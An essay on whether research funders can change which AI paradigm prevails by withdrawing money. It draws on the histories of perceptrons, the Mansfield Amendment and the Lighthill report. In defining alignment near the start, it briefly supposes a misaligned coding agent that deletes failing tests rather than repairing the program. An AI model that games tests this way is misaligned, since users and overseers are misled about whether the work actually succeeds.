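# Withdrawing Funding to Steer Which AI Paradigm Wins

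## The question and the terms it needs

For decades, a few government agencies supplied much of the money for artificial intelligence (AI) research. From the 1960s on, they several times stopped funding a line of work, in some cases for many years. The periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell most are called "AI winters", though historians dispute whether the 1970s count as one. The agencies withdrew funding because of slow results, high costs and little military use. A more recent motive is safety. Some approaches to AI may be harder to make safe than others, and a funder who believed this could refuse to pay for the harder ones and hope that an easier one takes over.

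A funder supports two approaches to AI, A and B. It decides that A looks harder to align than B and stops funding A. The question is whether B then wins, meaning that developers come to build the most capable systems using B.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a program that fails its tests. An aligned agent would repair the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which also makes the failures go away.

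### Three approaches to AI

A paradigm is a broad approach to building AI, with its own methods, tools and community of researchers. Three paradigms recur in the history of AI funding.

Symbolic AI manipulates explicit symbols using rules or logic that people have written. XCON, a program that Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, applied hundreds of such rules to customers' orders to work out which parts each machine needed.

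Neural networks learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units. The older name for this approach is connectionism. If a network is shown thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs, and its connections are corrected whenever it gets one wrong, it will learn to tell the two apart without anyone writing down what a cat looks like.

Statistical methods estimate probabilities from data. For example, a speech recogniser built on a hidden Markov model works out which sequence of words most probably produced the sounds in a recording.

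These approaches overlap. Neural networks also estimate probabilities from data, and one product can combine all three approaches. People also define paradigms differently. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) separates paradigms of technique, roughly how a system works, from paradigms of artefact, roughly what kind of thing it is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the current paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capability, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. Under that definition, a rival would have to be quite different, such as a system that hardly learns at all or a software copy of a human brain. The definition matters to a funder because ending support for "neural networks" would cut different grants from ending support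 for "scaling".

Today's leading systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that data passes through successive layers of connected units, and that training adjusts the strength of each connection, called a weight, whenever the model makes a mistake. The method is called deep learning when the network has many layers. It succeeded at tasks where hand-written rules had failed.

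Researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1970s and early 1980s had great trouble finding major funding, yet neural networks are now the leading approach. This counts against the view that a funder can choose the winner by withdrawing money, but less strongly than it first appears. Symbolic AI did hold the lead for years, and nobody observed how quickly neural networks would have matured with steady funding. What would have happened without the cut is called the counterfactual, and most disagreements about the old cases are about it.

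For a funder today, approach A would most likely be deep learning. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the case for calling such a system safe currently rests heavily on searching for dangerous behaviour and failing to find it. Researchers don't understand the systems' reasoning well enough to guarantee safety. The same review describes a small line of work, "safety by design", which looks for alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer. These alternatives are candidates for approach B, but none is close to competing with deep learning.

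### What a funder can do, and what can follow

Withdrawal means that a funder ends or refuses support for one line of research, A, and does not move the money to a rival line, B. Redirection means that the funder takes money from A and gives it to B. The two are easy to confuse because an agency that announces a cut rarely says where all the money went, but they should have different effects. Withdrawal only hurts A, while redirection also helps B, so if B gains after a redirection, it is hard to tell whether the cut to A or the new money for B caused the gain. Some real decisions combine the two. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of ALPAC, a committee that US government sponsors had set up to judge machine translation research, found no need for further investment in that research and recommended computer aids for human translators instead.

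Substitution occurs when other funders, firms or countries replace some or all of the money that the first funder withdrew. Full substitution would leave A's budget unchanged.

A cut that does bite can have three results.

A funding cut can slow progress overall, delaying both A and B. This may happen because they share laboratories, students and computers, or because the cut damages the whole field's reputation.

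It can delay A alone. A arrives later than it would have, and still arrives first.

Or it can change the winner, which is the result that the funder wanted.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart these are. Suppose that whichever approach first reaches a certain level of maturity keeps its lead from then on. Without a cut, A would need *a* years to get there and B would need *b* years, with *a* smaller than *b*. The cut delays A by *x* years and B by *y* years. B gets there first only if

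*a* + *x* > *b* + *y*, which is the same as *x* − *y* > *b* − *a*.

For B to win, the cut must delay A more than B, by a margin larger than A's existing lead. Suppose A is ten years away and B is fifteen. If the cut delays A by four years and B by none, A still arrives first, in year fourteen. If it delays A by seven years and B by none, A arrives in year seventeen and B wins in year fifteen. If it delays A by seven years and B by three, A arrives in year seventeen and B in year eighteen, so A still wins, but both arrive later than they would have without the cut.

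Even a large cut to A's funding can fail to change the winner if A was far enough ahead. A slows down in all three results, so telling them apart requires evidence about B.

A delay alone may still be valuable to a funder who cares about alignment, because it gives other people four more years to work on making A safe. But that is a different aim from making B win, and a funder should know which of the two its funding decision is meant to achieve.

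### Differential technology development

The general idea behind such a cut is called "differential technological development", a term Bostrom (2002) proposed in *Existential Risks*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom, a philosopher, thought that bans on a commercially valuable technology would probably fail, but that people might still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Later writers often shorten the term to "differential technology development", and the idea's merits are contested.

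Bostrom's definition has two halves, and withdrawal carries out only the slowing half. Redirection carries out both.

In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, an earlier version of which was titled *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into advice for institutions, including government research funders and philanthropies. In the published version, they say the strategy requires the ability to anticipate or identify what technologies will do and the ability to change their relative timing. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their model case is low-emission energy, where the harm was well understood and cleaner alternatives already existed. Neither is true of a choice between AI paradigms, so their conclusion may not apply to it.

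### Five conditions for a successful cut

Those two abilities break down into five conditions for a funder who wants to change which paradigm wins by withdrawing funding. The first condition concerns foresight, and the other four concern timing.

1. The funder picks the right target. A really must be harder to align than B, and the funder must know this while both are immature. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives examples of how badly well-informed people disagree about much simpler cases. A shield against nuclear missiles sounds purely defensive, but many analysts thought it would make a first strike more tempting to the country behind it. If the funder gets the target wrong, success on the other four conditions makes matters worse.

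2. The funder controls enough of the money. If it supplies a twentieth of A's budget, the most it can take away is a twentieth. In the 1960s this condition was within reach for ARPA, the US defence research agency (DARPA after a renaming in the 1970s), which was AI's main funder until the 1990s. Since then, as *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) recounts, the decisions have moved from officials in Washington and other capitals to venture capitalists and startups. The sums have changed as well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts this year's AI investment on course to exceed the gross domestic product of a top-30 national economy.

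3. Others do not replace the money. This works together with the funder's share. If the funder supplied a share *s* of A's budget and others make good a fraction *r* of what it withdrew, A loses *s*(1 − *r*). A funder with 60 per cent of the budget, half of it replaced, has cut A by 30 per cent. Substitution is likeliest when A looks profitable, and a profitable A is presumably the kind that worries the funder most.

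4. The funder acts before lock-in, the state in which an approach's lead sustains itself and later changes in funding no longer reverse it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that the current paradigm already has a large first-mover advantage. Companies have built data centres that a different paradigm could not use as efficiently, and universities and firms have trained a workforce in the matching skills. A switch would strand those investments. The paper concedes one pressure in the other direction: as the cost of staying at the frontier climbs, a cheaper alternative becomes more attractive. Its overall judgement is still that the current paradigm will attract the vast majority of research investment. Acting early has its own price, because the earlier the funder acts, the less anyone knows about which approach is harder to align.

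5. The cut does not slow the rival as much as the target. Money is only one channel for this, and reputation is another. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the machine translation report, writes that it ended substantial US funding for some twenty years and also told the public and other scientists that machine translation was hopeless. For years afterwards an interest in the subject was something to keep quiet about. A stigma like that attaches to the goal, and it would have hurt anyone with a new method for reaching the same goal.

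The fifth condition is looser than the arithmetic above. To change the winner, A's delay must exceed B's by more than A's existing lead, so delaying A slightly more than B is not enough. Redirecting the money makes this easier, since B may then speed up, which makes *y* negative.

Failing any one condition defeats the purpose, though a funder that provides very little of the money may do no harm either. The conditions also conflict, because a funder has the most leverage early, when the field is small and the funder's judgement about the target is least reliable.

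### The main cuts

The table lists the main occasions on which funders cut or ended support for AI research, along with the reasons that the funders or their advisers gave or that historians usually report. None of these reasons is that an approach looked dangerous or hard to align. The cases can still show what happens to a line of research after it loses funding, which bears on the last four conditions.

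| Date | Funder | Line of work | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | US government sponsors | Machine translation | ALPAC found it slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation |
| From 1969 | US funders | Neural networks | A 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert stressed the limits of the simplest networks |
| 1969–74 | ARPA / DARPA | Undirected academic AI research | A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, required research with a direct military mission |
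| 1973 | British government | Most AI research in British universities | A report by the mathematician James Lighthill found that AI had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives" |
| 1974 | DARPA | Speech understanding at Carnegie Mellon | The system understood spoken English only if the words came in a particular order |
| 1987–88 | DARPA | Expert systems (symbolic programs that apply specialists' rules) and other AI | The new head of its computing office dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and wanted to fund only the most promising technologies |
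| 1992 | Japanese Ministry of International Trade and Industry | Fifth Generation computer project | The project ended with its main goals of 1981 unmet |

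## One dominant funder and the first neural networks

Between about 1965 and 1971, American research on neural networks dwindled from several well-known projects to a few isolated individuals. The usual explanation is *Perceptrons*, a book in which Minsky and Papert (1969), two MIT researchers who favoured symbolic AI, set out mathematically what simple neural networks could not do. In this account, funders then stopped paying for the research and the field died. *Historical Context and Timeline*, a chapter of university course notes, still presents the episode as a cautionary tale of how one influential book can redirect a whole field.

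The dates do not fit, because by about 1966 two of the three main American groups had already given up neural networks and the third had failed to get the money it wanted. The fullest evidence is in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), an Edinburgh doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with the researchers and the officials who had funded them. They were recalling events from about twenty years earlier, after neural networks had come back into fashion, so their memories may not be fully reliable.

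### The machine

A perceptron is a simple neural network that learns to sort patterns into classes. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, published the idea in 1958, and the laboratory built a hardware version, the Mark I, which had a "retina" of 400 points in a 20-by-20 square, 512 association units and 8 response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 retina points through fixed random connections. Each response unit added up the signals from the association units, each multiplied by its connection's weight, and fired if the total passed a threshold. When the machine gave a wrong answer, the training procedure adjusted those weights. No other connections could change, so researchers now call the machine a single-layer perceptron.

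Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights would perform a classification, the training procedure would find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The proof did not establish which classifications the machine could perform.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the work on the perceptron, announced it at a press event in Washington in July 1958. In a simulation on an IBM computer, the perceptron told squares on the left of its field from squares on the right in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence one day. The simulated perceptron only grouped images by how much they overlapped on its retina, so it could not have told triangles from squares of about the same size scattered over the field. Rosenblatt admitted this limit in print in 1958 and 1962.

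### What the book proved and what it guessed

The basic difficulty appears even in a network with two inputs and one output unit. To make the output fire only when both inputs are on, each connection can have a weight of 1 and the output a threshold of 1.5. One active input gives a total of 1, which is below the threshold, and two give 2, which is above it.

Now suppose the output should fire when exactly one input is on, a rule that logicians call "exclusive-or". Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* cannot be below 0. With one input on, the unit must fire, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. With both on, the total is therefore

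*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*,

and the unit fires when it should stay silent. No weights satisfy all four cases, so training can't help.

Minsky and Papert extended this kind of reasoning to whole images. In their introduction, they complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "local" so loosely that the machines they described belonged to mythology. In the book they tried to replace such talk with theorems. They thought a perceptron was interesting only if it reached its answer by combining many small, local observations. They therefore asked how many points of the retina a single association unit would need as inputs, and called the largest such number the perceptron's "order".

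One of their test cases was parity, deciding whether the number of active points is odd or even. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. They proved that computing parity requires at least one association unit connected to the entire retina, so it can't be done with local units alone.

Another was connectedness, which means deciding whether the active points form one joined figure. Its order grows without limit as the retina grows. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would each have to take input from many hundreds of points.

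They also gave a shorter proof for machines whose association units each receive input from only a small circle of the retina. The proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing its left end joins the pieces, and so does changing its right end, but changing both leaves it in two pieces, which is the same pattern as exclusive-or. Let *s* be the original figure's total minus the threshold. The machine must output "not connected", so *s* ≤ 0. Suppose the left change adds *a* to the total and the right change adds *b*. Each change alone must produce the output "connected", so *s* + *a* > 0 and *s* + *b* > 0. It follows that *a* and *b* are both positive. No unit receives input from both ends, so the two changes together add exactly *a* + *b*. The total is then above the threshold, and the machine wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

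Nobody refuted these proofs, but people disputed how much they mattered. Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could solve both problems easily and with little memory. David Block, a Cornell mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that humans are bad at them too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. His reply is a reasonable defence of a model of human vision, but a weaker one of a machine meant to interpret aerial photographs for the military, one of the uses funders had in mind.

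Researchers also knew they could get around the limits by adding an intermediate unit, now called a hidden unit. In a network that computes exclusive-or, this unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it sends −2 to the output. With weights of 1 on the inputs and an output threshold of 0.5, one active input gives 1, so the output fires. Two active inputs give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output does not fire. J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or in a 1961 review of the field to explain why networks needed more layers.

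Nobody had a dependable way to train a multilayer network. When the output is wrong, any of the earlier connections may be at fault, and the perceptron's training rule did not adjust them. Minsky and Papert offered no theorem on this question, only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile," which they left to others to confirm or reject. Block protested that the abilities of multilayer perceptrons were still mostly unexplored. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Because the mathematics did not require that reading, Olazaran attributes it in a 1996 article to the institutions of symbolic AI, including its control over resources.

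### Where the money was

Neither approach had much money in the 1950s. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. When Minsky and John McCarthy started their AI project at MIT in 1957, they received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The same military patrons funded both approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, worked mostly on Air Force and Navy money. ONR began supporting Rosenblatt in July 1957, as KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* notes, and also helped fund Minsky's early work at MIT, according to *Communications of the ACM*.

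That changed in 1962, when ARPA opened an office for computing research. It chose to build a few centres of excellence: MIT, Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon University) and, after McCarthy moved there in 1963, Stanford. At MIT, roughly a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a programme on shared computing, went to AI. This was about $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives attached. Newell later said nothing like it had been in the researchers' wildest imaginings. The sociologist James Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75 per cent of US funding for AI in the ten years from 1964.

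Marvin Denicoff, then an ONR official, said his agency had funds at the level of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. If he meant a typical yearly grant, the AI share of Project MAC was at least fifteen times as large.

Rosenblatt may have had more than that. Richard O'Brien, head of Cornell's biology division, said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither man gave a breakdown. O'Brien spoke of several agencies, and Rosenblatt was by then also studying memory in rats and a method for detecting planets around other stars, so the larger sum may cover much besides perceptrons. Denicoff may also have remembered the usual size of an ONR grant rather than Rosenblatt's total.

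### How the groups stopped

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford stopped working on neural networks without any funding cut that we know of. Widrow, an engineer, had built a machine called Madaline with one layer of adjustable connections, and he and Marcian Hoff had developed a training rule known as LMS. The group tried hard to train a second layer. Some experiments with small networks worked, but the researchers never found a general method, and Widrow named that failure as the main reason for stopping. Meanwhile, the LMS rule was working well in other applications. It could make an antenna ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories and elsewhere later used the same techniques in modems and to remove echoes from telephone lines. By about 1966 Widrow had moved to signal processing, where he could prove that his ideas worked.

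At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group built a machine called Minos, with 6,600 adjustable weights, partly for military tasks such as classifying map symbols. In one trial the researchers trained it on 75 slides of such symbols. It was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes through the set, when a projector fault ended the training. New slides would have been harder. The group also could not train a second layer of weights. Rosen recalled that money was running out and that each small improvement took more effort than the last.

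The project's funding ended in 1966, and the group moved to symbolic AI. Its members spent months discussing what would get them into the main field of AI, and settled on a mobile robot, later named Shakey. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. By Rosen's account, selling the robot to ARPA still took a year and a half to two years, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons and knew the group's background. ARPA eventually funded the robot, and SRI became one of its leading symbolic AI centres.

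The researchers at SRI had reached a technical dead end and were losing their grant at the same time, and the largest funder in the field would pay them to do something else. Their recollections don't show which of these would have been enough on its own to make them change subject, but the funder's preferences clearly influenced what they chose next.

Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons, and until his last years he was developing a large one called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak. ONR went on supporting some of his smaller projects but would not fund perceptrons on the scale he wanted. Denicoff was certain that well before *Perceptrons* appeared, Rosenblatt had failed to raise more money, and said he had been unsuccessful at both ARPA and the National Science Foundation. Denicoff thought part of the trouble was that Rosenblatt offered science, while a funder on ARPA's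 scale wanted a large practical benefit. According to Marshall Yovits, who had managed his ONR funding, Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. Yovits could still work with him, and it is unclear whether the missing clearance deterred other agencies.

### A refusal with the effect of a cut

ARPA had little or no neural network money to withdraw, but it still had a great deal of leverage because it was paying for things that the whole field needed. A funder's leverage over a line of research therefore depends on more than its share of that line's budget.

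Computers were the most obvious of these. They were so expensive, Fleck observed, that ARPA's preference for a few centres effectively barred other groups from competing. The SRI group did not get a digital computer for its simulations until June 1964, late in the Minos project. Until then its researchers had to learn what they could from hardware they built themselves out of lenses, photographic masks and magnetic cores, while a symbolic researcher at MIT could test an idea by writing a program.

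ARPA's money also paid for training. The National Research Council records that graduate enrolments grew quickly at each of ARPA's AI centres, and those students learned LISP and the symbolic approach. SRI could hire one of them when it wanted to move from neural networks to symbolic AI, whereas a laboratory moving the other way would have had far fewer people to choose from.

Symbolic AI's prestige is harder to trace to ARPA, because some of it came before ARPA's money. Its best-known early programs and LISP date from before 1962, and researchers had produced them on modest grants. *Computers and Thought*, the main collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963 because their progress was "barely discernible". A funder who read the field's literature would have had a respectable reason to prefer the symbolic approach. Over time, though, that preference helped to produce evidence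 in its own favor. In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as support for theirs, although there had been little money in the United States for anyone to develop one.

The critics of neural networks knew that funding was at stake. Papert wrote in 1988 that part of the drive behind *Perceptrons* came from seeing funding and energy dissipated on misleading attempts to apply neural networks. Minsky recalled that by 1965 the neural network groups were trying to get money for bigger machines, although they did not seem to be going anywhere. Papert also told the story as a fairy tale, reprinted on the website Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*, in which a jealous "artificial sister" wants to keep the funds of "Lord DARPA" for herself. She sends Minsky and Papert to kill her sister, who stands for research inspired by the brain.

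This account is incomplete. The evidence that ARPA turned Rosenblatt down comes from the memories of naval officials, and ARPA funded research on pattern recognition, the perceptron's main task, at the centres it had chosen. It also supported the rival approach generously while refusing Rosenblatt. The case is therefore closer to a redirection of funding than to a pure withdrawal, and we can't infer from it what the refusal alone would have done.

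### Would more money have helped?

Both naval officials doubted it. Yovits thought a large perceptron would have been pointless in the 1960s because building one properly required chips with very large numbers of components, which did not yet exist. Denicoff offered a general theory that a funding programme achieves 80 or 90 per cent of its total progress within a few years, after which the work becomes slow and difficult. He had heard many researchers say that one more year or one more million dollars would have been enough.

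These officials' agency had declined to pay, and they had an interest in believing that the money would have made no difference. But Yovits was not hostile to Rosenblatt, and in the same interview he warmly defended him against the charge of publicity-seeking. The officials' doubts also agree with what the researchers reported. Widrow, Rosen and Rosenblatt ran separate groups with different machines, and all three got stuck on training more than one layer. Their shared difficulty is better evidence of a real technical obstacle than anything in Minsky and Papert's book.

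The argument about hardware is weaker than the argument about method because it applies to the giant machine Rosenblatt wanted but not to small multilayer networks. The exclusive-or example needs only one hidden unit, and SRI had built a machine with thousands of adjustable weights. A group with a good training rule could have shown something useful on the equipment of 1965.

The rule that eventually worked was back-propagation, which passes the output error backwards through the network to work out how much each earlier connection contributed to it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams presented it in *Nature* in 1986. Until then, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*, networks had corrected errors only in the final layer. But Dobson and Mosteirin write in *perceptron* (2025), their book about Rosenblatt, that he had sketched a theoretical version of "back-propagating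 error correction" in 1962, and that the 1986 team rediscovered it and made it practical. Rosenblatt's own 1962 list of unsolved problems included an efficient way to train the earlier connections, so he did not think he had the answer.

The officials' case leaves out another use for a larger budget, which could have paid for a dozen mathematicians and some computer time to work on a problem that everyone in the field had identified. The officials were asked, in effect, whether a bigger machine would have succeeded, and it probably wouldn't have. Because the beginnings of the idea were already in print, I would not assume that the mathematicians would have needed 24 years. They might not have succeeded in five either, since Widrow's group was capable and tried for several years without success.

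O'Brien gave a different account of the end of Rosenblatt's funding. He called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", the 1969 law that tied military research to military needs, and said that the money had disappeared within a few years. He was speaking at a memorial for Rosenblatt, a colleague who had just drowned in a boating accident on his 43rd birthday, and sympathy may have shaped his account. The amendment may well have ended Rosenblatt's last grants, but it can't explain the decline of the field, because Widrow and SRI had left before it passed. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, when agencies began to ask for more direct returns.

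### Funding, failure and the critics

Technical failure is the most likely main cause. If someone had found a good training method in 1965, Widrow would not have had his main reason for leaving, SRI would have had something to show its sponsors, and even ONR's small grants could have kept the work going. Without such a method, ARPA money would have paid for larger machines with the same weakness.

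Funding mattered more for the recovery than for the original crisis. Approaches get stuck fairly often, and usually some students and a few rival laboratories keep trying, but in the United States ARPA's choices had left very little money to support them. Nobody knows how much of the long wait for back-propagation was due to this lack of money. If most of it was, funding deserves more of the blame than the departures of 1965 and 1966 suggest, because the technical failure would itself have resulted partly from too few people working on the problem.

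The critics' campaign is the hardest to weigh because it started long before the book. Minsky had debated Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, published similar objections in 1961 and occasionally consulted for the SRI group. The neural network researchers whom Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had done damage by the mid-1960s. But they did damage because the machines had real problems, most of which Rosenblatt had listed himself.

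The book's own effect came later, when it discouraged people from returning to neural networks. Small groups in the United States, Europe and Japan carried on. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT from 1967 to 1975, remembered indifference and political hostility from Minsky and Papert. Minsky said the book had discouraged research because it was too good. By his account, he and Papert had spent a year too long on it and proved all the easy results, which left nothing for a student to do.

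## The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

Around 1970, two outside interventions put symbolic AI's funding at risk. The US Congress restricted military research in 1969, and in 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI. Congress wanted less military money in universities, and the British council was dealing with one troublesome laboratory, so neither was trying to choose between paradigms. Still, symbolic AI had the most to lose from both interventions. Neural networks should therefore have gained if trouble for the leading approach were enough to help a rival.

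### One sentence in a procurement law

The Mansfield Amendment, Section 203 of the US military procurement act *Public Law 91-121*, became law on 19 November 1969. It barred the Defense Department from funding any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The ban applied only to money authorised by that act, which covered the budget year ending in June 1970.

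Senator J. William Fulbright had introduced the sentence, and Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, still called it the Fulbright Amendment in *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969). Harvard had received $4.2 million in defence contracts the year before, mostly for pure research with no direct military use. The newspaper said that the bill would end most of these grants if applied literally, but predicted that nobody would apply it that way.

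The amendment came to be named after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who explained its purpose with figures reported in Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research*. The Pentagon planned to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, while the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic science, planned to spend $277 million. Mansfield wanted the Pentagon's figure to fall to a quarter of the NSF's by mid-1971. At the NSF's 1970 level, that meant a cut of more than three quarters, to about $69 million. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, objected that the $311 million included a good deal of applied and classified work.

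Mansfield left it to Congress to decide whether the NSF should receive the difference. If the NSF did not, he said, the smaller total "would not be a national calamity". So when the amendment passed, nobody had settled whether it would withdraw money from university science or move that money to a civilian agency.

The House of Representatives voted in May 1970 to drop the restriction for the following year, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, but the Senate wanted to keep it. Their compromise, Section 204 of the US Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), became law on 7 October 1970. It required research to have only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and it left that judgement to the Secretary of Defense. Mansfield complained in Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate* that this was worse than having no amendment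 at all, because the department would now decide for itself which research was relevant.

Later histories often get this sequence wrong. Thomas Haigh's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in Communications of the ACM, dates the restriction on ARPA to 1973. *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), a history of DARPA's 1980s AI programme, describes the amendment as a ban on basic research that Congress repealed after a year. The 1969 text does not mention basic research, and Congress replaced its wording in 1970 rather than repealing it. (Congress did repeal a different section of the 1969 act, on payments to contractors for their own research.) The dates matter because the strict rule lasted less than a year and ended well before 1974, when the supposed first AI winter began.

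### What the Pentagon stopped funding

Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to check whether the Pentagon had complied. The auditors' results, in GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* of June 1970, were modest:

| Part of the Pentagon | Basic research projects reviewed | Projects disqualified | 1970 money involved |
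|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | $3.9 million |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | none |
| ARPA | about 400 | 0 | none |

The disqualified projects accounted for about 2 per cent of the $379 million available for basic research that year. Officials had already committed most of that money or were spending it in the Pentagon's own laboratories, so they cancelled only $2.2 million of planned spending.

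The auditors pointed out that one year's figures understate the loss, because the Pentagon funded most projects one year at a time. Seventy-two of the disqualified Air Force projects cost $3.9 million in 1970 and had received nearly $19 million before that. Many would probably have continued for years.

The projects that failed the test included a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay, research on how migrating swans might collide with aircraft, and work in pure mathematics. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects. But the Pentagon had issued no common standard, and reviewers disagreed widely. One Air Force committee rejected 88 astronomy projects, and a senior official then reinstated 73 of them. Officials told the auditors that nearly any project could pass if someone described it in the right phrases.

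The auditors thought ARPA had read the law more broadly than the armed services had. For example, they questioned a project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, on which ARPA had spent or planned to spend nearly $9.6 million. That was more than the combined 1970 funding of all the disqualified projects.

The amendment also coincided with a larger cut. Donald MacArthur, a senior official in the Pentagon's research office, told Physics Today that the department had to reduce basic and applied research by 13 to 15 per cent that year anyway, and that he expected the amendment to account for less than this. People could therefore easily blame the amendment for ending grants that the general cut had ended, perhaps including Frank Rosenblatt's.

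The National Research Council records that several of the Pentagon's basic research programmes in computer science moved to the NSF because of the amendment, but individual researchers were not guaranteed NSF funding. William McElroy, the NSF's director, told Physics Today in April 1970 that he had asked for $10 million for new proposals, and that projects dropped under the amendment would have to compete with all the others.

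Physics gives a rough idea of how much lost funding the NSF could replace. The NSF's budget rose by $16.2 million between 1969 and 1970, while the three other agencies that paid for most university physics cut $51.3 million, according to figures that a White House science official presented and Physics Today published. Even if the whole increase had gone to physicists, it would have covered less than a third of the loss. Much of that loss was unrelated to the amendment, and computer science may have done better.

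### Relevance on paper

ARPA had started looking for military uses before Congress required it. Its director testified that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and tried to steer the work towards defence. By his account, the amendment mainly meant that ARPA had to write down each project's military relevance.

In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (Aspray, 1989), Feigenbaum, who ran an AI project at Stanford, said that the researchers knew almost nothing about the military and that their first attempts to explain how their work would help it were silly. ARPA's staff took over the job and attached their own statements, which the researchers never saw, to the proposals. Students later obtained some of these documents under the Freedom of Information Act and confronted John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, about military work he was supposedly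 doing but had never heard of.

This suggests that the amendment changed the paperwork more than the research. Feigenbaum nevertheless called it "the end of Eden". Before the amendment, a researcher could send ARPA a short statement of what seemed important and change direction halfway through the year without asking. He thought the amendment itself was a small burden, but the first of many that made ARPA slow and bureaucratic.

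A change in ARPA's budgeting had a similar effect. Under Lawrence Roberts, the computing office gave AI a formal programme and its own budget line. Until then, much of the AI money had been part of larger programmes, such as MIT's Project MAC, where few outsiders would notice it. Now the office had to defend AI by name to the Pentagon and Congress. According to the National Research Council, ARPA's funds for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "diminish much", but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results.

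Roberts was an unlikely person to enforce military relevance. He told Norberg (1989), in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts*, that he had largely avoided military systems throughout his career. He was in charge when the office's AI spending came under pressure, and he had already tried the main alternative, neural networks. As a student, he had written a program that used one to recognise handwriting, but it was not accurate enough to be useful.

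The pressure increased around 1970 or 1971, when Stephen Lukasik, ARPA's director, asked what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum helped assemble a long written answer from researchers around the country. He thought the best evidence in it was his own program, DENDRAL, which used rules drawn from chemists' knowledge to work out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. At a meeting of ARPA's researchers in about 1972, Lukasik drew the usual course of an ARPA project as a curve that fell to zero after five years. He drew a horizontal line across the board and said it represented AI, his long-term investment.

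Feigenbaum admitted that this was a "Stanford-centered view", and he was remembering events from nearly twenty years earlier. But his story fits the Council's account of the funding. Two or three years after Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research it needed, ARPA's director promised symbolic AI more security than his other projects had.

### Lighthill's three categories

The main centre of AI research in Britain was Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, where the researchers were quarrelling with one another. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, chose Lighthill to review the field because he was eminent and worked outside it. Haigh writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's funding. If so, the report served at least partly to carry out a decision already made, and a more favourable reviewer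 might not have saved the laboratory.

Lighthill divided AI into three categories and gave each a letter.

Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for specific practical jobs such as reading printed characters, designing mechanical parts or guiding missiles. Lighthill thought this work had achieved some success, but only where designers had built in a great deal of knowledge about the job.

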